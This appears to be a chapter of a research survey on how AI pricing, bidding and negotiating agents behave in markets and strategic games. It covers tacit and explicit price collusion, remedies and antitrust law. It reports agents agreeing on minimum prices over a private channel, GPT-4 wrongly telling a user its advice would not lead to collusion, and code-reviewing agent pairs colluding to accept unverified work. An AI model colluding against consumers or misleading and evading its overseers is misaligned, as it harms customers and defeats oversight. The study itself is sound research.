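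The programs could not communicate, yet their profits settled between the competitive and monopoly levels. Programs that had simply failed to learn how to compete might also charge too much, so their response to price cuts was stronger evidence of collusion. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both gradually returned to the high price over several rounds. This punishment made undercutting costly, which the theory of repeated games requires for collusion to last.

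Critics doubted that pricing algorithms would learn to keep prices high outside a simulation. Q-learning is slow. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the set-up and trained the programs until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. Few shops could run that much trial and error with real customers.

The high prices could also come from too little exploration. A program that stops experimenting early may never discover that a lower price would earn more, and two such programs can appear to collude even if neither would punish a price cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites two studies in which this happened. Another study found that prices could depend on whether the programs also learned from what they would have earned at other prices.

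Assad and colleagues (2024) studied pricing in a real market, using areas of Germany where only two petrol stations competed. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits tacit collusion, which takes at least two firms, but the study does not show what the software was doing. Software can also raise prices in other ways. Lee reports that Brown and MacKay found that all sellers' prices rise when some sellers can change theirs faster than others.

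### Language models that need no such training

A language model is already trained, so a shop can use it immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether these models would also keep prices high. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They gave each agent the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, provide the demand formula, or say that the rival was also a program.

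The researchers compared two prompts. In the first, they told the agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged the agents to try risky or aggressive options and reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were clearly higher with the first, where some exceeded the monopoly price and profits were close to the monopoly level.

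The reminder gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, the agents answered yes all 20 times. A seller could therefore choose the wording that leads to higher prices without knowing it has this effect.

To test whether an agent's plans affect its prices, the researchers restarted saved games and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each change was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

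It is less clear that the agents punish price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, agents given the first prompt cut theirs by only about 0.01 on average in the next round, and agents given the second prompt by about 0.002. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, but responses this small would not make undercutting unprofitable. The agents may have kept prices high mainly because they expected a price cut to start a price war, even though their rivals would not have responded that way.

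In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the newer GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The effect persisted, with an average price of 1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second, which produced an average price below that level.

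Fish and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording in auctions where two agents valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should leave the bidders with almost no profit. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the researchers noted in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when they noted that higher bids win more often.

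### Patience and data

In these experiments the two sellers usually had the same model and the same instructions, though real competitors may not. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and they repeated some tests on GPT-5-mini. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95 ("patient" below) or 0 ("short-sighted"). With a discount factor of 0, only the current round counts. The table shows average prices in markets with two sellers, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

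| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |

The DeepSeek prices follow the theory closely. A short-sighted seller has no reason to give up profit now to earn more in later rounds, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a price cut. GPT-5-mini's prices also fell when the sellers differed, but they stayed above the monopoly price, so the differences did little to protect customers.

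GPT-5-mini's highest price, 2.31, barely benefited the sellers. By the demand formula, two firms that charge it earn about 0.24 each per round, compared with 0.22 if they competed, while their customers pay 57% more than the competitive price. The sellers seem to have stopped searching at a bad price rather than colluded effectively.

Fish and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. The effect may have been small because the prompt did not say how much to discount later profit, whereas an agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores it completely.

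### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They reported prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all of these against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table compares each market with its own benchmarks, calculated from the demand formula.

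| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price, which the theory does not predict. Four sellers raised the price by about as much as two did, but took 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two. Five sellers did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The price reported for five sellers is the average of the lowest price in the last round, so it understates what a typical seller charged. Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but their results support only the weaker claim that collusion becomes slower and less complete with more than three sellers.

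### Markets with different kinds of software

When Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program, the two did not settle on a stable price within 1,000 rounds. The final price was 1.51 if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. By contrast, a 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter one reached 1.78, almost as high as the price two large models reached, but took more than twice as long.

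Lee tested whether models from different companies would disrupt each other. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in different combinations, and each combination was run 20 times for 200 rounds. Lee measured the sellers' profits on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit.

| Market | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Four Claude sellers | 0.79 |
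| Four Gemini sellers | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 0.24 |
| Four GPT sellers | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Claude and two GPT | −0.04 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because they priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that many customers bought nothing. On average, mixed markets captured 0.31 of the gap and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one of each model did much worse than the single-model average, but that difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

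Each Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and each Claude seller at 2.50, and prices fell over roughly the first 30 rounds. After that, both models mostly kept their prices unchanged. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers only 18%. This supports the suspicion that language models often keep prices high without doing much to punish rivals that undercut them. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, because a seller that prices slightly below a rival that rarely retaliates gets more of the customers.

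### Private messages and replaced partners

Sellers that can talk can agree on a price directly instead of working one out from each other's behaviour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game among three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

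Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic also describes this as collusion but does not report the price levels. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum price, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition.

If a regulator did catch two colluding agents, the seller might have to replace one. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested replacement with pairs of agents that checked each other's code, after a pilot with pricing agents failed to give a usable test. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the log was too long for their message channel. Accepting work without reading the full log usually earned a reward, and pairs came to do so regularly.

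Cahyono then erased one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the pair soon colluded again. With Gemini, this happened within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Erasing both memories after the reward had stopped ended the collusion in every run. Pricing agents may behave differently, but the result suggests that replacing one seller's agent will not end collusion while high prices remain profitable and the other agent remembers them.

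### Which remedies lower prices

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but its effect varies widely between models. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction lowered the average price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04. This is barely above cost and well below the competitive price, so a firm that included the instruction would lose nearly all its profit. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding despite similar instructions. A regulator would also find it hard to check what a private prompt contains.

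Garra compared three remedies in the same two-seller market. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging the agents for expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the prompt that had encouraged high prices. Adding another active seller had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with that extra seller, but a regulator would have to find a firm willing to do this or run one itself.

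Damages discourage high prices because they grow with the overcharge. Suppose a firm has a one-in-three chance of getting caught and must then repay three times what it overcharged. Its expected damages equal the overcharge, so a price above the competitive level earns it nothing extra per unit and loses customers. A fixed fine does not depend on the size of the overcharge. In economist Joseph Harrington's model, which Garra adapted, fixed fines have no effect on the price that a lasting cartel eventually charges.

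Another approach is to control how some sellers respond. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, studied markets in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Language-model agents produced too little, which kept prices high. When the researchers made the few largest firms choose the most profitable output given recent market results, prices returned to the competitive level. This would be a heavy intervention in a real market, because a regulator would have to dictate how the largest firms make decisions and understand the market well enough to check compliance.

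The average price set by DeepSeek agents fell substantially, from 1.80 to 1.58, when one seller lost access to the other's past prices. Keppo and colleagues connect this to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose pricing software used competitors' non-public information. Limiting sellers' access to data is less useful where prices are public, as at petrol stations and in most online shops.

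### A law that looks for an agreement

In the world's largest economies, competition law punishes explicit agreements on price, but tacit collusion is largely legal. A petrol station owner who matches the price across the road breaks no law. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* attributes this tolerance partly to the belief that people find tacit collusion very difficult. A ban would also be hard to obey, since a seller cannot ignore a price that everyone can see.

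People who form a cartel often leave evidence in emails or meetings. Language-model agents can reach the same prices when their owners have asked only for high profits, and an owner may not know what strategy an agent is following. In an exchange that Fish and colleagues reproduce, a user asks GPT-4 whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion, and GPT-4 answers that it would not. According to *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), investigators also cannot rely on an agent's stated reasoning to reveal collusion.

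Courts could look at results instead of agreements, but this makes it harder to decide who is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers did the most to keep prices high and DeepSeek sellers earned the most from it. Penalising whoever raised the price would miss the firm that gained most, and penalising profit could punish a firm for slightly undercutting its rivals.

Authorities have begun to adapt. A recent California law protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

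*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes a stricter approach. Regulators would assume that agents which reason in writing will collude. Before using one to make market decisions, a firm would have to show, through tests in representative situations, that the agent does not undermine competition. The paper answers several objections:

- Simulated markets leave out much of what makes real ones unpredictable, such as changing costs and unknown demand. The paper replies that real markets also have stable competitors and regular seasons, which make collusion easier.
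- The proposal would hold machines to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully follow a rival's price. The reply is that the law can tolerate this in people only because they rarely manage to sustain it.
- Courts can already infer coordination from market data. But high prices have many innocent causes, so without a way to tell them apart, courts would either miss collusion or punish lawful firms.
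- Technical safeguards, or competition among companies that sell AI services, might solve the problem. The paper answers that firms have little reason to choose an agent that earns them less.

The second reply depends on machines colluding tacitly more reliably than people do, and the experiments do not show this for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 often priced competitively, and several GPT models set prices above the monopoly price.

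Certifying the model alone would also not be enough, because prices depend on the prompt and the other sellers too. Changing a few words in the prompt changed GPT-4's prices, and a firm could rewrite its prompt after passing the test. In Lee's experiment, two Claude sellers and two Gemini sellers together captured 92% of the possible gain from collusion. When GPT replaced Gemini, the four sellers captured none of it.

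## How language models play games, from 2022

In the pricing experiments, small changes to a prompt changed the prices that agents set, even though the available profits stayed the same. Mechanism design, however, assumes that agents respond to payoffs. Since 2022, researchers have tested this assumption by having language models play standard games from experimental economics.

One early test was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects it. A player who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they find unfair. According to *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), the answers of models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closely followed human trends, but also varied with the simulated players' names and genders, which don't affect the payoffs.

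In work published in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated two-player games. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can succeed by acting in its own interest, but poorly in games where the two players had to coordinate.

### Free riding in public-goods games

Economists call the shared-pool game from the Democratic AI experiments a public-goods game when the pool is split equally. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play one for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the pool again grew by 60%. A contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, but if all seven agents contributed everything, each would end the round with 32 tokens.

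Before contributing, agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from another agent. The prompt included the rules but no goal. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders |
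|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. All five contributed less than the four ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. However, o3-mini contributed more on average at its higher reasoning settings, so the amount of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. At the highest setting, its agents earned about 37 tokens per round. They would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished, so punishment probably destroyed more tokens than the contributions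 created.

Newer models do not generally free-ride. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Turning on written reasoning made little difference to how often a model cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time with or without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it.

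The developer and the model version mattered more. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over about the same period. The ranking is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the cheaper ones also played each other.

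Affonso told the models how many rounds there would be, so backward induction predicts defection throughout. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with a typical 10% to 20% for people. This may be because it values cooperation for its own sake or because it didn't apply backward induction, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

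In repeated public goods games, people usually contribute less as the rounds go by. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that only one of eleven language models did the same. Seven ended the game contributing more than at the start, and three ended where they began. Costly punishment, which helps human groups cooperate, backfired with the models, and contributions fell furthest among those that spent the most on it.

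### GT-HarmBench

How models play abstract games for a few tokens may be a poor guide to how they make decisions that could do serious harm. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote games with higher stakes for *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started with 1,612 entries in a public catalogue of AI risks, of which GPT-5.1 classified 604 as involving strategic interaction. GPT-5.1 then turned these into stories with the payoff structure of one of six two-player games and filtered them for realism and correct structure, which left 1,535 scenarios. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the scenarios by type of game and agreed on 26.

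In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

This report has not yet described two of the games. In chicken, two drivers race toward each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same activity, but each prefers a different one.

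Cobben and colleagues scored each pair of choices in two ways. Utilitarian accuracy is the fraction of games that end in the outcome with the highest total payoff, and Nash accuracy is the fraction that end in a Nash equilibrium. The table shows average utilitarian accuracy for 15 models, each playing against a copy of itself.

| Game | Scenarios | Utilitarian accuracy | Is the best outcome an equilibrium? |
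|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 0.47 | No |
| Chicken | 379 | 0.77 | Not always |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 0.47 | Yes |
| No conflict | 28 | 1.00 | Yes |

The overall average was 0.61. In the prisoner's dilemmas, scores ranged from 0.02 for Grok 4.1 Fast to 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.5. The low scores in the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes have a different cause. In those games, a player gives up nothing by reaching the best outcome if the other player does its part, but the models had trouble guessing what their partner would do, as in Akata's experiments.

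The researchers then tried five classical remedies on six models, whose baseline was 0.44 for Nash accuracy and 0.62 for utilitarian accuracy. Each remedy was a passage added to the prompt, so any payments or constraints on the players existed only in the story.

| Remedy described in the prompt | Nash accuracy | Utilitarian accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Non-binding messages before play | 0.52 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
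| Binding contracts | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Payments that depend on the actions | 0.39 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
| Contracts with penalties | 0.42 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
| A trusted mediator who recommends actions | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Welfare can rise while equilibrium play falls because the two scores reward different outcomes in a social dilemma. If two players in the standard prisoner's dilemma switch from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, their total payoff rises from 2 to 6, which raises utilitarian accuracy, but they leave the game's only equilibrium, which lowers Nash accuracy. If two players in a stag hunt switch from hare to stag, welfare rises and Nash accuracy stays the same because both outcomes are equilibria. If mismatched players in a coordination game start to match, both scores rise.

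Models with a lower Nash score may still have responded to their incentives. Cobben and colleagues describe the cooperative choices as departures from equilibrium, which is true only under the original payoffs. An enforced penalty changes the payoffs and can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, as Christoffersen's contracts did.

The mediator's success is harder to explain by incentives. A recommendation changes no payoffs, and a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore advice to cooperate. Prisoner's dilemmas make up 32% of the benchmark, so an overall score of 0.93 is possible only if at least 78% of those games ended in mutual cooperation. The mediator, the most effective remedy, therefore seems to have worked partly because the models followed a trusted adviser's suggestions. Designers can use this tendency, but it also lets anyone who manages to pose as the adviser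 influence the models.

Payoffs affected the models' choices in the game of chicken. When the prompt said that the other player would swerve, models often went straight, which is the best reply to swerving. Both players responded this way, and the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

### Numbers, stories and assigned identities

Cobben and colleagues also varied how they presented the games. Adding explicit payoff numbers to the stories raised Nash accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 7.7 percentage points on average and lowered utilitarian accuracy by 10.6 points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, Nash accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 0.91. Most models play much as the theory predicts when a game looks like a textbook exercise, and more cooperatively when it looks like a decision about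 weapons or medicine. In the coordination games, shuffling the order of the options lowered accuracy by 10.5 points, because models had been coordinating by choosing whichever option came first.

An agent's assigned identity can override its payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. They varied whether each agent received a description of its role's motives and whether it saw a table of the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices.

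In 12 of the scenarios, the equilibrium was for everyone to take the environmentally harmful option. Agents given the role descriptions almost never reached it, even when they also had the full payoff table. When they had the table but not the descriptions, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%, while the other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, never did.

In the other 41 scenarios, the equilibrium was for everyone to protect the environment. Without role descriptions, Qwen2.5-32B reached it 96% of the time when it couldn't see the payoffs, but only 17% of the time when it could. A payoff maximiser would have reached the equilibrium in both kinds of scenario, so removing the role descriptions did not make Qwen2.5-32B one. The prompt without role descriptions also told agents to act strategically, which may have pushed them toward selfish choices. These were small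 models, and stronger ones may be better at using a table of 16 outcomes.

### Simpler rules for bidders

A social dilemma has no single right answer, since a model that cooperates may be generous or confused. A second-price auction is a cleaner test because bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, asked whether models do this, and whether simpler rules help. (Parkes is the co-author of the *machina economicus* thesis.)

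The idea came from research showing that people often bid wrongly in sealed-bid auctions and do better in ascending clock auctions. In a clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder says whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. A bidder's best strategy is to stay until the price reaches their value for the item. When all bidders do this, the winner is the same as in the sealed auction and the price is essentially the same.

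The clock auction is also obviously strategy-proof, a condition the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. The condition requires that, at any point where a player might depart from the best strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose a bidder's value is 30 and the clock is at 20. Leaving now earns 0. Staying, with a plan to leave at 30, can't earn less than 0. In the sealed auction, the worst result of bidding 30 is also 0, but a bid of 25 could win at a price near zero and earn almost 30, so the condition fails. To see that 25 is no better than 30, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid.

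Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes. The table shows the average difference between bids and true values.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

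All four models bid too low in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to bid too high. The models' written plans suggest why. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o wrote this plan in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of auctions where the winner paid the third-highest bid. Its plans therefore depended little on the payment rule, which is the part of an auction that a mechanism designer controls.

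Explanations also reduced errors. Telling bidders that "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95, and laying out the possible outcomes cut it to $1.29, though both results weaken after correction for the twenty prompts the researchers tried. Extra reasoning did harm when it directed attention to something irrelevant. Asking bidders to predict their rivals' behaviour increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. In a school-admissions mechanism where honest rankings are also a dominant strategy, asking the model to plan for a first rejection raised ranking errors from 4.2% to 7.8%, while one safety statement cut them to 0.2%.

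Stronger models need less help and are better at estimating a game's payoff. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 estimated the payoff of unfamiliar board games correctly 88% of the time, compared with 69% for people. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed auctions, bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their true values by an average of only $0.03 under the standard rules. But when the rules described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often derived the correct equilibrium for the wrong kind of auction, a first-price one. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

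### Whether a model has anything to gain

One objection is that language models don't really play games, because they have no payoffs. A model that bids badly doesn't lose money as a person would. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, make a careful version of this objection. In most experiments, researchers write the stakes into the prompt, for example by telling agents to maximise their points. The results then depend largely on the payoffs the researchers chose, and reveal little about what the models would pursue without such an instruction.

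Anagnou and Salge suggest that training leaves models with "emulated stakes", tendencies to act as though something were at stake. They discuss an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted on questions with no right answer after simulated colleagues had argued for the other side. The models gave in more often when the ballot carried their name or counted toward a fictional performance review.

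The usual reply is that economic analysis doesn't require an inner stake, only choices consistent enough to be described as maximising something. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this approach to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and to Sydney Afriat, who proved in 1967 exactly when it works. Assuming that more is always better, a shopper who buys basket A on a day when basket B is cheaper, and B on a day when A is cheaper, cannot be maximising any fixed utility. If a finite record of purchases contains no such contradiction, directly or through a chain of baskets, some utility function fits all of it. Applying the test to language models takes some interpretation because a prompt is not a budget.

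Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. A model gives each possible next word a score, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. Between two options A and B, the model picks A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

where u_A and u_B are the scores. With a gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, it picks A 73% of the time. Economists have used this formula since the 1970s to describe people's choices, with utilities in place of scores. The formula fits whatever word a model picks, so the match is no evidence of stable preferences. That depends on whether the scores stay consistent from one choice to the next.

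The twelve models were mostly consistent when choosing among investments. They ranked options without cycles, rejected those that were worse in every respect and responded smoothly to small changes. All were averse to risk, to different degrees. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. These shifts seldom reversed a choice unless the model was nearly indifferent.

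*Utility Engineering* (2025) argued that language models have coherent value systems of their own. If so, offering a model something it values should make it try harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

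The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work.

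This is the best evidence for the objection, since the preferences were consistent and still did not act as incentives. But the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and their work did get worse when the prize was funding for something harmful, so at least some outcomes affected effort. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with the main result. Removing mention of payment barely changed how consistent GPT's choices were, and multiplying the stakes made Qwen's choices less consistent.

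*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that more capable agents need not become utility maximisers. Some theorists expect these gaps to close because an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. According to the paper, that argument is weaker than many have presumed, since an agent may have no preference at all between some options and still avoid every such trap by following a suitable rule.

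### What a designer may assume

If a capable model has an explicit goal and plainly stated payoffs, and one strategy is clearly best, a designer can expect it to play roughly as game theory predicts. The goal in the prompt then serves as the model's preference. Training can also instill preferences. Buchanan and Foster adjusted an open model's weights to give it chosen levels of risk aversion.

A designer cannot assume that a model will behave the same way after a change of wording, role or model version. An incentive-compatible auction works only as well as the bidders understand its rules, so the operator should test the exact description that agents will see on the models likely to take part. When choosing a format, the operator should also consider that an ascending clock auction is easier for agents than a sealed-bid auction.

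There is also little reason to think that promising a reward to the agent itself will motivate it. Payments and fines still affect the agent's principal, who keeps the profit and pays the penalty. A company that loses money on its agent's choices can rewrite the prompt or switch to another model.

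## Agents that bargain and trade for people, from 2022

An agent that sells a bicycle for its owner has to find out what the buyer will pay by talking, because it isn't given the payoffs in advance. How well it does this affects how much money its owner gets. Economists have had a theory since 1950 of how two such parties should split a gain, and since 2022 researchers have been able to compare that theory with what language-model agents do.

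### Splitting the gain from a sale

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 for a good and a buyer will pay no more than 70. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − p. The Nash bargaining solution is the price that maximizes the product (p − 40)(70 − p). That price is 55, so each side gains 15.

The solution also depends on what each side could do without a deal. If the buyer can get the same good elsewhere for 60, it can gain 10 without this seller, so only its gain above 10 counts. The product becomes (p − 40)(60 − p), and the price falls by 5 to 50, even though the buyer never uses the other offer.

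John Nash derived the product from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable split should meet. For example, the two sides should leave no gain unclaimed, and sides in identical positions should get the same amount. He assumed that both sides know the 40 and the 70, but real bargainers hide these figures. In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when the figures are hidden and the parties cannot be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile, no rule can secure every worthwhile sale while keeping both sides honest, leaving neither worse off than with no deal, and using no outside money. Myerson's own plan, for example, gave up a worthwhile sale one time in twelve.

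The solution also leaves out commitment. A buyer who could prove that it could not pay more than 45 would get the good for 45, because the seller prefers a gain of 5 to nothing. If the seller had also committed to accept no less than 65, there would be no sale.

People also disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ann and Ben must divide ten hours on a shared computer, and each hour is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Maximizing the product of their gains, as Nash proposed, gives them five hours each, for gains of 15 and 5. Equalizing their gains gives Ann two and a half hours, so that both gain 7.5. Maximizing the total gives Ann all ten. An agent that negotiates for a person needs some standard of fairness, and the person may never have stated one.

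### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. Before each turn they talk in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Players need allies to advance, but promises aren't binding. In 2022 Meta's FAIR Diplomacy Team presented Cicero, the first program to play the full game at a human level while negotiating with people in ordinary language.

Cicero combined a language model with a separate planner. It used the board and the conversation to predict what every player would do. The planner then searched for moves that did well against those predictions. It penalized moves that strayed too far from how people play, because a human ally may not follow a plan that only a machine would choose. The language model wrote messages to fit the moves Cicero had planned for itself and the recipient. Filters then removed messages that made no sense or would have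 weakened Cicero's position.

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. This was the first strong result in negotiating with people through language, but the score does not measure negotiation separately from planning, and good planning alone would have raised it. The planner also worked only for Diplomacy.

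General language models have since become capable at bargaining. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the leading agents now perform at the level of MBA students. It draws on 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 sessions between language-model agents.

### Opening high and then giving way

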